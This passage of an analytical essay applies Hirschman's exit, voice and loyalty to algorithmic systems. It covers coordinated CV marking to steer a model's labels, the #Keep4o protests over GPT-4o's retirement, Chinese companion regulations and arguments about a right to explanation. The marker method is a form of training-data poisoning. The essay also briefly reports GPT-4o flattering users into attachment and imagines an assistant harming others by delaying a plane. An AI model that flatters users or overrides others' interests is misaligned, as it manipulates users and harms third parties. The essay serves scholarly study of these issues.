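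But many decision subjects have no data worth withholding. The hiring vendor pymetrics trained its models on its clients' current employees, so an applicant who refused to play its assessment games would have lost her chance of the job without weakening the model. The employees did have useful data, but they already had jobs and little reason to withhold it on behalf of applicants. A benefit claimant usually has to supply her data to get paid.

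### Changing what a model learns

People whose data are used to train a model can also try to change what it learns. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) presents a mathematical model of a group whose members agree to alter their data in the same way before a company trains its software. One person's data make almost no difference in a large dataset, but a small group can have a considerable effect if its alteration is rare enough in other people's data.

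Suppose freelancers on a platform want its software to label them as web developers. They all add the same unusual marker to their CVs, such as a particular dash after every twentieth word, and set their skill label to "web developer". If the software learns to connect the marker with the label, it will give that label to later CVs that contain the marker.

The group's success, S, is the share of CVs that would get the label once someone added the marker. It depends on α, the fraction of people in the group, and ξ, the fraction of ordinary CVs that already contain the marker. The simplest version of the main result appears in *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey that Hardt co-wrote:

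S ≥ 1 − ξ(1 − α)/α

If 1,000 of 100,000 CVs belong to members of the group, α is 0.01. If one ordinary CV in 1,000 already contains the marker, ξ is 0.001 and 99 of the other 99,000 CVs have it. The formula gives 1 − 0.099, so the group succeeds at least 90.1% of the time. This is because the best possible software gives each kind of marked CV the label that is most common for it in the training data. Even if all 99 outsiders have a different label, they can change the result for at most 99 of the 1,000 members.

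The marker's rarity therefore matters as much as the group's size. If one ordinary CV in 100 contained the marker, 990 outsiders would have it, and the guarantee would fall to 1%. The group might still do better, because the formula gives only a minimum.

Hardt and colleagues tested the idea on nearly 30,000 real CVs from a platform for freelancers, training a language model more than 2,000 times to recognise IT skills. When the group could change both the text and the label, it succeeded consistently with fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training CVs. When it could change only the text, it needed about a tenth of the CVs that already had the desired label, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset. Even then, the model included the label among a person's skills but did not reliably rank it first.

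The gain to the freelancers also depends on how much more work the platform gives to people with that label. If people who cannot build websites used the marker too, clients would soon stop trusting the label, and qualified freelancers might lose work. The formula assumes that the company does nothing in response, but an engineer who noticed a dash after every twentieth word could delete the dashes before training.

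A group must also persuade people to join when they could benefit without joining. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with a calculation. Suppose full success is worth 1 to each member, joining reduces a member's gain by 0.2, and people who stay out get half the benefit. If the group's success rate is S, a member gets S − 0.2 and a non-member gets 0.5S, so joining is worthwhile only if the group already has a success rate above 40%. Above that rate everyone has a reason to join, but somebody has to pay or persuade the first members.

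Later research has studied conditions closer to a real campaign. Members may not all follow the instructions correctly, and Karan and Vincent (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, found that poor coordination could in some cases reduce a group's success from 100% to just under 60%. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) shows that when several groups try to influence the same software, each group's success depends on its size, how unusual its signal is, and whether the others share its aim. Because organisers will seldom know exactly what other groups are doing, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, worked out guarantees that a group can calculate from partial knowledge of the others, and checked them on artificial data and US census data.

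Privacy protection can also make it harder for a group to change a system. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2025) tested a training method that limits how far any one person's record can affect the model and adds random noise. The tests used CVs, images and bank marketing data, and in every case stronger privacy meant that a group needed more members to succeed. A company could use privacy as a pretext for resisting such groups, though the researchers found no evidence that any company had. Strong protection also made the model less accurate, so using it as a defence would hurt the company too. Members may also want some of this protection, because it makes them harder to identify.

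In simulations of a music recommender, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that fans who coordinated changes to their playlists could influence what the software recommended, while other users' recommendations stayed largely the same. Changing a single playlist had little effect. The study left building an app to organise the fans for future work. None of these experiments involved a group of people acting on a company's live system, so the evidence that software would respond to a coordinated group is stronger than the evidence that people could organise one.

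Coordinated changes of this kind are neither exit nor voice in Hirschman's sense, because the freelancers keep using the platform and never ask its managers for anything. If they succeed, the managers may not know that anyone was dissatisfied. The freelancers resemble the Polish courier who logged in as a car driver, but they also change how the software treats other people.

The method also requires software that learns from data the group can alter. Students in 2020 could not change their schools' past results, and Robo-debt used a fixed rule that did not learn from data.

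## What does loyalty to an algorithmic system mean?

Most people who deal with an algorithmic system neither leave it nor try to change it. They stay for many reasons, though a company may call all of them loyal.

| Reason for staying | Example | What might end it |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment | A subscriber likes her chatbot's manner and would miss it | An update that changes its manner |
| Hope | She trusts that the next version will fix its mistakes | Several versions that do not |
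| Lock-in | She cannot move her files and chat history to a rival | An easy way to move them |
| Resignation | She dislikes what the company does with her data but thinks its rivals do the same | A rival that clearly does not |
| Ignorance | A bank customer does not know that software scores her | Finding out |
| Neglect | A subscriber has stopped caring about the service but still pays for it | Noticing the payments |

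Hirschman used "loyalty" to mean only attachment. Later researchers have used the word for other things, so their findings about "loyalty" are hard to compare. Clark and colleagues, who modelled Hirschman's scheme as a game, used it to mean the silence of people without power. The researchers who added neglect to the scheme meant something closer to hope.

### Staying without caring

Caryl Rusbult and colleagues added neglect to exit, voice and loyalty in a 1982 study of romantic relationships, and Dan Farrell applied the same four categories to jobs in 1983. They classified responses as active or passive, and as helpful or harmful to the relationship.

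| | Helps the relationship | Harms the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Voice | Exit |
| Passive | Loyalty | Neglect |

In this scheme, an unhappy but loyal employee waits for things to improve. An employee who neglects the job arrives late, misses days and makes more mistakes.

Software that evaluates people at work seems to have similar effects. *Employee Well-being in the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises earlier research, links absenteeism and lower engagement to a belief that AI is unfair. In one of its examples, freelancers whose AI-generated scores dropped unpredictably became less engaged and more inclined to leave. Their neglect may have been a step towards exit rather than an alternative to it.

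Neglect is harder to see in people who use software as customers. A listener who no longer bothers to skip songs she dislikes may lead a music service to recommend more of them. After 50 rejections, a job applicant may send the same CV everywhere and leave the optional questions blank. The employer's software would then score her lower, and the employer would think she was a weak candidate without realizing she was discouraged.

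### What retention figures can tell apart

A retention figure is the share of customers who are still with a company after a given time. On its own, it does not distinguish between the six reasons for staying. Usage data can help identify neglect, for example if a subscriber has not logged in for three months, although some people are content to use a service rarely.

A company could measure lock-in with an experiment, though one that profits from lock-in has little reason to do so. Suppose a company has 1,000 subscribers and gives a random 500 of them a tool that moves their chat history to a rival. If 60 of these leave within a month, compared with 10 of the other 500, the tool led about 50 people to leave. Roughly one subscriber in ten had therefore been staying because moving was too much trouble.

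Attachment, hope and resignation may all produce the same pattern of use, so the company would have to ask people why they stay. A customer may also stay with a bank for 20 years without ever hearing of its scoring software, so the bank can't infer her view of the software from the fact that she stayed. The supermarket chain has no retention figure for rejected applicants.

A company that looks only at how often people log in might wrongly conclude that they are satisfied. For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 people who had used AI companions for between four months and five years. Participants described harms such as unwanted sexual content and emotional dependence. They generally kept using companions, though one deleted a companion and another left a platform. Many were resigned about privacy, and one said the "genie is out of the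 bottle".

### The #Keep4o movement

The best-documented case of attachment to an AI system involves GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Many users liked its warm conversational style, and they campaigned under the hashtag #Keep4o when OpenAI removed it.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most ChatGPT users |
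| 8 August 2025 | Promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers |
| 12 August 2025 | Offered it to all paying users by default |
| 29 January 2026 | Announced that it would retire the model |
| 13 February 2026 | Removed it from ChatGPT, with one exception |
| 3 April 2026 | Ended the exception, for customised chatbots in business, enterprise and education accounts |

OpenAI gave no warning of the first removal. The older models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5, as the software developer Willison (2025) noted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, but users got 15 days' notice of the later one. Developers could still use versions of GPT-4o in their own software, but a thread on OpenAI's developer forum gives 14 January 2027 as the date when that access will end too.

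Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed the first protest using 1,482 English-language posts that 381 accounts published on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and coded what it said about the model. About 27% of posts expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Some posts did both, and 59% fitted none of the study's categories.

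Many people who depended on GPT-4o for work were somewhat locked in, because they had spent time learning its quirks and building routines around it. Other users described an attachment to the model itself. One, who had given the chatbot a name, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A tool that transferred every conversation to another company's model would have helped the users who were locked in more than those who were attached.

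Lai argues that this view of the companion left people without an exit. When Soulmate, an earlier companion app, shut down, some users tried to recreate their companions on other services. The #Keep4o users mostly thought their companions could exist only in GPT-4o, which only OpenAI could provide. Many also relied on ChatGPT for work or study. On Lai's account, they had only voice left, so they demanded that OpenAI reverse its decision.

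The argument explains why Lai found few stories about moving to another service, but the sample would probably contain few anyway, because people who quietly switched to a rival had little reason to post under #Keep4o. Some users did leave or threaten to. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions in protest, and one post Lai reproduces reads, "Maybe it's time I get used to Gemini."

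These users could leave OpenAI, but they could not take GPT-4o with them. Hirschman's loyal members are attached to the organisation that has got worse. Many of these users were instead attached to the product and angry with the company, so once OpenAI removed the model, their attachment gave them no reason to keep paying.

Lai also found that posts complaining of losing a choice were more likely than other posts to demand rights (27.7% compared with 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to use the language of grief or friendship. The link was strongest in posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", of which 51.6% made claims about rights, but there were only 31 such posts. Complaints about lost choice and demands for rights are also close in meaning, since a claim about users' rights is often a claim about choice. Still, the result suggests that many people objected to how OpenAI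 had made the change as well as to the loss itself.

### Eight months of posts

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) followed the movement for longer, from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts and classified them with a small language model, GPT-4o mini. The model marked 57,419 of the posts as having enough content to analyse.

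Only 1,331 of these (2.3%) were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent. These figures fit Lai's argument, though people who had found an alternative would again be less likely to use the hashtag.

The campaigners also wanted more than the model's return. In 46% of the 27,560 posts that contained a specific demand, they asked OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them. They asked for continued access in 42%, and for compensation or a similar remedy in only 1%.

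Wu's exact figures are provisional. So far, Wu has checked only the coding of reasons, by comparing how five models and one human researcher coded 200 posts. Agreement between the researcher and the majority of the models was moderate for most categories. Wu has not yet checked the coding behind the 2.3% figure in this way.

### What 0.1% of users meant

When OpenAI restored GPT-4o, Altman said the company would watch how much people used it before deciding how long to keep it. In January 2026, OpenAI said it was retiring the model partly because "only 0.1% of users" still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026).

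This figure is weak evidence of how many people wanted GPT-4o. According to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI's (量子位) *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), campaigners pointed out that free users could not choose the model and that ChatGPT kept switching paying users to GPT-5. Suppose 10 million people use ChatGPT on a given day and 5% of them pay. If 0.1% of all users choose GPT-4o, that is 10,000 people, or 2% of the 500,000 who have the choice. Some of the other paying users may have preferred GPT-4o but not bothered to switch back.

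Since at least September 2025, ChatGPT had also been moving some conversations about sensitive or emotional subjects to a different model, regardless of which model the user had selected. This may have made GPT-4o less useful to the people most attached to it, and so lowered the figure that OpenAI later cited.

Even an accurate count would not show how much the model mattered to each person, because someone who asks GPT-4o for a recipe counts as much as someone who talks to it every night. OpenAI had learned more from the protests. It said that users' complaints had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and let people adjust how warm the models were. This fits Hirschman's view that managers can learn what is wrong through voice, though the campaigners wanted GPT-4o itself.

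OpenAI could fairly reply that it cannot maintain every old model for a small minority. The attachment was also arguably a symptom of a fault in the model. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, and families later sued the company over the model's effects on users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one critic's view that the model had become so good at pleasing people that they fought its retirement.

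If the critic is right, GPT-4o had influenced its users' judgement, as happened with the courier and the claimant, so the protests do not show that it was good for them. But this argument is too convenient for a company to rely on without evidence about particular users, because the company could treat any strong complaint as a reason to ignore the person making it. The argument also applies poorly to people who wanted GPT-4o for creative work.

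The campaign continued after February, but its demands shrank. Campaigners first asked OpenAI to restore the model, and later to publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that others could run it. By July 2026, a coalition was asking OpenAI to at least promise not to delete the weights. A petition to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT had 23,930 signatures by 11 October, but the model's return in August 2025 remained the movement's only victory. By contrast, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists.

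### AI companions in China

Many of the users in China who lost AI companions in the summer of 2026 looked for other services. In April, five government agencies had issued rules for AI services that imitate human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction. Among other things, the rules forbid companies to encourage harmful emotional dependence or to offer minors virtual partners or relatives. They took effect on 15 July. Around that date, ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qianwen and Tencent's Yuanbao withdrew the characters that users had created. Other companion services, including ByteDance's Maoxiang, stayed open with new restrictions.

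In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 89 posts on the social network RedNote, together with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies. They chose the posts to capture a range of experiences, so the study cannot show how common each response was.

Some users copied their companion's description and chat history to another service, and a few rebuilt it on their own computers. Others deleted the app or stopped paying. Many who moved a companion said it seemed like a stranger, even when it had all the old messages, but some felt the same companion had returned. One user attributed this to rebuilding the character, the model and the shared memories together. Lai's argument therefore depends on what people think their companion is, because those who thought of it as something they could move had an exit, though often a poor one.

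Users in China also complained to the companies, appealed to consumer agencies and organised boycotts, sometimes while trying another service, so some combined voice with exit. Some people kept their old accounts in case their companions came back, which is loyalty in Rusbult's sense. ByteDance could count those on Doubao as retained users, although the feature they were waiting for no longer existed.

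The protesters also disagreed about whom to blame. Some thought the government had left the companies little choice. Others pointed out that Maoxiang was still running and suspected ByteDance of steering them towards a more profitable product. Some called people who switched to Maoxiang "traitors" and wanted to leave bad reviews to put pressure on the company. Maoxiang's users objected that this would endanger their own companions. A few people argued against drawing outside attention to the services, because the government might then restrict the ones that remained.

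### Does attachment lead people to speak up?

Hirschman thought that loyalty "activates voice", and in both cases some people protested because they were attached to something. But researchers who collect protest posts cannot see attached users who kept quiet, so they cannot show that attachment makes people more likely to speak up.

The Chinese case suggests that loyalty can also suppress voice. People whose companions were still available had a reason to discourage protest, because they might lose those companions as a result. The interviews by Eom and colleagues also show attached users coping privately, for example by reminding themselves that they were talking to software. Some did complain, but companies ignored or blamed them. Less attached users were more willing to consider changing platform. This evidence is stronger support for Hirschman's claim that loyalty delays exit than for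 his claim that it activates voice.

It is also hard to explain why #Keep4o persisted by its chance of success. In the earlier example, a loyal subscriber would find a complaint worthwhile only if it had at least a one in four chance of working. By October 2026, few campaigners can have thought their chances were that good. Hirschman's later view that people sometimes take part for the sake of taking part fits them better. Two weeks after OpenAI retired the model, more than 30 of them gathered outside the company's offices with several hundred paper cranes and messages about how the model had helped them.

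### People with nothing to be loyal to

These cases are a poor guide to how decision subjects will behave. GPT-4o's users knew the model by name, chose it and noticed at once when it disappeared. A borrower does not usually know which model scored her and would not notice if her bank replaced it. She may be attached to the bank, and a claimant may believe strongly in the welfare state, but these feelings do not extend to the software.

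Most decision subjects who stay are therefore more likely to be locked in, resigned or unaware than loyal. Johnson and colleagues point out that opting out is often difficult or impossible. An agency that took a claimant's staying as approval would be making a worse mistake than OpenAI would if it read its usage figures the same way, because ChatGPT's paying users could at least choose another model.

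People can protest against a system without feeling any attachment to it. The English students of 2020 felt no loyalty to the algorithm that graded them, and they got it withdrawn within days. Hirschman's idea of loyalty explains little here because the students could not leave. They also wanted to get rid of a system, unlike the #Keep4o campaigners, who wanted to save one.

### AI systems that are loyal to users

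Some researchers use "loyalty" in the opposite direction, to mean a duty towards the person who uses the software. *AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) defines an AI system as loyal to the extent that its designers minimise and disclose conflicts of interest and make it put users' interests first. This definition is modelled on the duty that a doctor owes a patient or a lawyer owes a client. A shopping assistant that recommends whichever product earns its maker the most money would be disloyal in this sense.

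Aguirre and colleagues propose that designers remove clear conflicts of interest and prominently disclose any that remain. They do not think disclosure is enough, because companies would hide the conflicts in long terms of use or show so many notices that people stopped reading them. They also propose that designers make the system's goals open to inspection and preferably let users adjust them, for example to give privacy more weight than price. Ideally, the system should learn from its user's choices what she values.

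This reversal would add to Hirschman's scheme a duty that the company owes its customer even if she cannot leave and does not complain. In his account, the loyal customer makes an effort for a company that may not deserve it. A companion designed under this duty would not exploit a user's attachment to keep her subscribed. But Aguirre and colleagues also suggest that loyalty could be a selling point, and a company that adopted it for that reason might drop it if customers had nowhere else to go. Another option they consider is legal enforcement, without which the duty would not protect people who cannot leave.

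It is also hard to specify what loyalty requires. If a chatbot learns what a user values from her choices, and she keeps returning when it flatters her, it may learn to flatter her more. Aguirre and colleagues want assistants to prompt people to reflect on their habits. This would help, but somebody still has to decide when a person's choices are a bad guide to her interests.

An assistant that is loyal to its user may also harm other people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a user who has accidentally arranged dinner with the UN secretary-general on the same evening as an anniversary dinner with his wife. His AI assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues reply that a loyal assistant should give other people's interests the weight that its user would give them, with a minimum that the user cannot remove. They accept that people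 with bad intentions would still misuse such assistants.

For the woman who scored 52, the main problem with loyalty to the "user" is that the hiring program's user is the supermarket chain. A more loyal program might serve the chain better and leave her worse off. The program also could not be loyal to all 400 applicants in the same sense, because it cannot put them all first when there are only ten jobs. She could have a loyal assistant of her own, which might find a mistake in her application or help her draft an appeal. That would make it easier for her to object, but the chain would still decide whether to reconsider her score.

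## What does the framework leave out about giving reasons?

If the woman who scored 52 asked for a review, the supermarket chain could reread her application, confirm the rejection and send her a second email as uninformative as the first. In Hirschman's terms, she would have used voice unsuccessfully. His terms do not cover the separate problem that nobody told her why she was rejected.

Exit and voice both give managers information from members that helps them find and repair faults. The framework doesn't require managers to explain why the service got worse, or why they chose to repair it or not. A railway whose trains ran on time again would count as having recovered even if its shippers never learned what had gone wrong.

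Hirschman advised a patient with a vague complaint to keep talking to the doctor. He valued this conversation because it could improve the treatment. That gives the doctor a reason to explain when explaining helps, but not a duty to explain.

Hirschman's complaint about silent exit also applies in reverse. An applicant who gets an ordinary rejection email learns that the chain turned her down, but not whether the cause was her experience, her answers or a gap in her CV.

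### A loan refused because of a postcode

Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 600. A borrower's income and payment record earn her 625 points, but the lender's program deducts 40 because of her postcode, which leaves her with 585. The same application from a postcode with no deduction would have succeeded. If the lender tells her this, it has given her a true explanation, meaning an account of what caused the decision.

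She may still ask why her postcode should count against her. To answer, the lender needs a justification, meaning an account of why the decision was right or acceptable. It might tell her that 9% of borrowers in her postcode fail to repay, compared with 4% elsewhere, and that it has to be careful with its savers' money. This answer also depends on a claim about fairness, that a lender may hold the records of people's neighbours against them, and she can reject that claim even if she accepts the figures.

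Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* describes a similar problem in child protection. A program might rate a child as high-risk because of the parent's postcode, shopping habits or employment history. The parent might use this information to get the decision reversed, but would still not see why the decision had been appropriate. Kasirzadeh's *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) makes the same point about Nora, an imaginary job candidate. Showing which parts of her CV a program relied on does not show why anyone should trust its prediction. For this reason, Kolářová and Schmude's *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (2026) argues that people who want to contest a decision need to know the rationale behind the system as well as how it works.

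An organisation can also have a justification without an explanation. Doctors have good grounds for recommending paracetamol, because long experience shows that it relieves pain, although researchers still do not fully understand how it works. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, use this example to show that people can reasonably trust something they do not understand. They also imagine a simple program for allocating donated organs that is fair except that it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Everyone could understand this program, and understanding it would make them trust it less.

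Writers who defend a "right to explanation" often mean a right to both explanation and justification, or mainly to justification. The main arguments differ on what an organisation should have to provide, and to whom.

### The argument from self-advocacy

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives the best-known argument. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), she treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. Such a limit needs to protect an important and widespread interest from a serious threat, do so better than the alternatives, and not cost too much. Her argument runs as follows:

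1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy within powerful institutions that they cannot avoid.
2. Opaque rules and algorithms threaten this interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information would.
4. Organisations can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. People therefore have a right to explanations from these institutions.

Informed self-advocacy, as she defines it, is the ability to put one's interests to the people who make the rules, plan one's conduct around those rules, and get mistakes or unfairness corrected. Josef K., in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, can do none of this because he never learns what crime he is accused of. Teachers in Washington, D.C., had a milder version of his problem. The city used a statistical model to help decide which of them to dismiss, and they could find nobody to explain the results.

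People cannot avoid an institution if it coerces them or distributes something they can hardly do without, such as credit or welfare benefits. In Hirschman's scheme, people who cannot exit are left with voice, and Vredenburgh's argument is about what they need to use it well.

To plan, a borrower needs to know which habits tend to lead people to repay their loans, and which of these the lender's rules favour. To object, she needs what Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation, which states the rule and the main reasons for it. This is a modest justification, because the lender does not have to show that every reasonable person should accept it.

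People may need an explanation even when they have evidence of unfairness. One employer after another rejected Kyle Behm without explaining why. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, used this information to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh argues that most people with the same evidence would not have recognised its importance. Similarly, an applicant who learns that she lost a job because of her credit score may not know that the employer was using it to judge whether she was trustworthy. Until she knows that, she can't argue that the score is a bad guide to trustworthiness.

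The argument about cost is more difficult. A simple explanation is cheap but may be useless, and it is expensive to fit a useful one to each person's circumstances. Vredenburgh answers that organisations should describe their rules in general terms and that people should have free access to experts who can help them apply the description. She takes an example from Eubanks's research in Indiana, where the state automated decisions about welfare eligibility. Claimants received notices refusing them benefits for "failure to cooperate". Before the change, they could ring a caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing, but now they had nobody to ask.

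This makes the right more expensive than it first appears, because caseworkers cost far more than letters. Vredenburgh also accepts that people cannot use an explanation to overturn a refusal without an appeals process, and that it is sometimes better to increase the supply of a scarce good than to advise people on how to compete for it. Her argument is convincing for people who can act on the reasons they are given, but it is less clear what it offers anyone else.

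### The argument from trust

Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* (2022), start from consent instead:

1. Consent to algorithmic decision-making is incomplete unless the company also gives people an assurance that they can trust it.
2. A company's readiness to explain itself afterwards is unique in helping to give this assurance.
3. A right to explanation afterwards therefore helps, in a way nothing else does, to complete their consent.

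The first step rests on the idea that a company using machine learning cannot say in advance everything its software will do with people's data, so someone who clicks "I agree" is partly relying on the company to behave well in circumstances neither can foresee. Kim and Routledge compare this person to a patient who lets a surgeon remove tissue. The patient has not agreed to every later use of that tissue in research, so researchers should give her a chance to refuse.

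They propose rights to two kinds of explanation. People whom a company has harmed or wronged should get a "remedial" explanation. In 2019, Jamie Hansson and her husband applied for the Apple Card, and his credit limit was twenty times hers, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was better. Customer service blamed the algorithm, and Goldman Sachs, Apple's partner, stated that it did not base decisions on gender. Neither response told her what had caused the difference. Anyone whose data a company uses, harmed or not, could also request an "updating" explanation to decide whether to keep trusting the company.

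It is hard to defend the claim that a readiness to explain is unique. Kim and Routledge later call it a fitting sign of commitment but "perhaps not exhaustive", and an independent audit or a guarantee of compensation might reassure people just as well. The argument is also weakest for people who had no real choice about consenting. Kim and Routledge accept that the right loses much of its basis when an organisation does not need consent, and a benefits agency acting under a statute usually does not need it.

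### Power that the public can judge

Arguments about legitimacy avoid this difficulty because they start from the power an organisation holds over people, whether or not they agreed to it. One version relies on public reason, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls. Because people in a free society disagree deeply about religion and morality, those who exercise political power over them should justify it with reasons they could all accept. Reuben Binns applies this idea to algorithmic systems. In Pamuk's summary, he argues that deployers must justify their systems by appealing to values that nobody can reasonably reject. A lender could hardly justify using postcodes by citing its founder's dislike of one part of town, but it might do so by citing the need to protect savers.

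According to MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, a short summary of Seth Lazar's paper, he argues for a publicity requirement under which people in general must be able to know how those with governing power use it, and to challenge them if necessary. Opaque computer systems increasingly help to govern, and if nobody can find out how these systems reach their decisions, the people in charge may be unable to meet this requirement.

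On both views, reasons are also for people other than the one the decision concerns. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, include even people with almost no personal stake. They cite the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who found that Google searches for names associated with Black people were more likely to produce ads suggesting that the person had an arrest record, whether or not this was true. White people lost little from this, but Rubel and colleagues argue that they also had a claim to know about it, because citizens need such information to judge how their society works.

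Pamuk thinks Binns gives citizens too small a role. If philosophers can work out in advance which values nobody could reasonably reject, citizens receive justifications but have no say in what counts as a good one. Pamuk argues against Lazar that a system can satisfy the usual procedural requirements and still be unfair. For example, England's 2020 exam algorithm was properly authorised, followed rules and did not discriminate on any legally prohibited ground, but the public rejected it because it favoured private schools.

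According to Pamuk, critics of the algorithm learned most from the government's defence of its choices, which let them trace the lower grades to the government's aim of limiting grade inflation. The head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department lost their posts. Pamuk calls the kind of defence the government gave a system-level justification. It requires officials to say why they set up the system, what they designed it to achieve, which errors they were prepared to risk, and who gains and loses from it.

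Officials can publish technical information about a model without giving reasons for their choices. Allegheny County released much of the data behind its child-welfare model and commissioned outside evaluations, but researchers still disagree about whether the model is biased. Pamuk argues that county officials have yet to defend their choices in a public forum that would reach the families most affected. Even if they did, a parent would not learn whether the records about her own child contained a mistake, so justifying the system as a whole cannot replace individual explanations.

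Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe people proper consideration, both in what they believe about a person and in how they act on it. This duty applies before anyone sends a letter. A lender that does not know why its program takes 40 points off a borrower's score may be unable to tell whether it has considered her properly, and an explanation after the refusal cannot make up for this. Hirschman's scheme leaves out this duty too, because it describes how members respond to an organisation's conduct, not how the organisation should treat them.

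### The case against a general right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases people have no such right. In their view, a right to explanations of individual decisions, explanations based on public reason, or explanations of whole systems is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to achieve what its supporters want. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar uses of science in public policy. When a government bases its response to an epidemic on a model that few citizens could follow, for example, people rarely claim a personal right to have it explained.

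Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they think these cases are too rare to support a right. How rare they are is an empirical question. Most appeals against refusals by Medicare Advantage insurers succeeded at least in part, so refusals that could be changed on appeal were common there. Even if the only problem was a missing document, somebody had to find out it was missing.

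Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) challenge the argument from self-advocacy. An explanation helps people defend their interests only if it is true and they can check it. Cordasco and Véliz argue that these requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where people have to discover the right criteria as they go. An experienced recruiter may recognise a good candidate without being able to state a rule that others could check. If the employer could use only such rules, it would choose worse candidates. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to detailed explanations, though legality, fairness or trust may require them in particular cases.

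This objection is strongest for hiring and weakest for welfare, where the law often sets the criteria. An agency that stops a benefit because someone earns too much can state the limit and the income it recorded without making its decisions less accurate.

Explanations may make the whole process more accurate even if they require a less accurate program, because people can use them to get mistakes corrected. Suppose an opaque program makes 80 mistakes in 1,000 loan decisions, and a simpler one that the lender can explain makes 100. The simpler program leaves fewer mistakes if borrowers use the explanations to get more than 20 corrected. The right choice therefore depends on how often people can use the explanations they get.

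Babic and colleagues argue that people can trust a model even if nobody can explain its individual decisions, as long as it is reliable and there is a good ethical justification for the way it distributes benefits and harms. They compare this to trusting medicines because of clinical trials and regulators. They are therefore sceptical about explanations but not about reasons, which puts them closer to Vredenburgh than either paper's title suggests. But a patient who does not get an organ may want to know whether the program had her blood group right, as well as why the rules are fair, and she may be the person best able to spot the error.

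Kim and Routledge argue that without an account of what happened, it is difficult to work out what needs correcting and who is responsible, and that a genuine apology includes such an account. This is their reply to the possible objection that people who have been wronged need compensation more than an explanation. A Robo-debt victim would surely have preferred a refund to a letter about averaging, but the case still supports Kim and Routledge. According to Vredenburgh, once campaigners had publicised the general method, people could challenge mistaken debts without knowing the details of how the agency had handled their own case.

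### Reasons as an aid to exit and voice

A defender of Hirschman can accept much of this and still argue that his framework needs no new category. On this view, reasons inform the choices he described, by helping people who leave find somewhere better and making it easier for people who stay to object.

The benefit can be large. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 claims and has made a correctable mistake in 100 of them. Claimants gain 1 if they win an appeal and lose 0.2 by appealing, whatever the result. Appeals succeed nine times in ten if there was a mistake, and never otherwise.

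| | The agency gives no reasons | The agency gives reasons that reveal any mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning, as each claimant sees it | 9% | 90% for 100 people, zero for 900 |
| Expected gain from appealing | 0.09 − 0.2, a loss of 0.11 | 0.9 − 0.2, a gain of 0.7, for the 100 |
| People who appeal | None | 100 |
| People who win | None | 90 |

The claimants on the right have no better alternatives than those on the left, and the agency has no greater need of them. But the reasons have made voice worthwhile for those with a good case and saved the other 900 from a pointless appeal.

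Rubel and colleagues tell the story of Catherine Taylor of Arkansas, who could use information in both ways. She lost a job at the Red Cross because a background-check company had confused her with an Illinois woman of the same name who faced a drugs charge. Once Taylor knew this, she could ask for a correction, which is voice. She could also warn the next employer before it ordered a report, which would improve her chances elsewhere. But the information could only help her so much, because at least ten other companies also held false reports about her, and one had a policy of not correcting its records.

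The defence works less well for people who respond to reasons by changing themselves. A borrower who learns that her debts are too high may pay some off and reapply to the same lender. She has neither left nor asked the lender to change anything. Vredenburgh regards such planning as one of the main uses of an explanation. Hirschman had less need to consider it because his customers were judging the organisation, whereas here the lender is judging the borrower.

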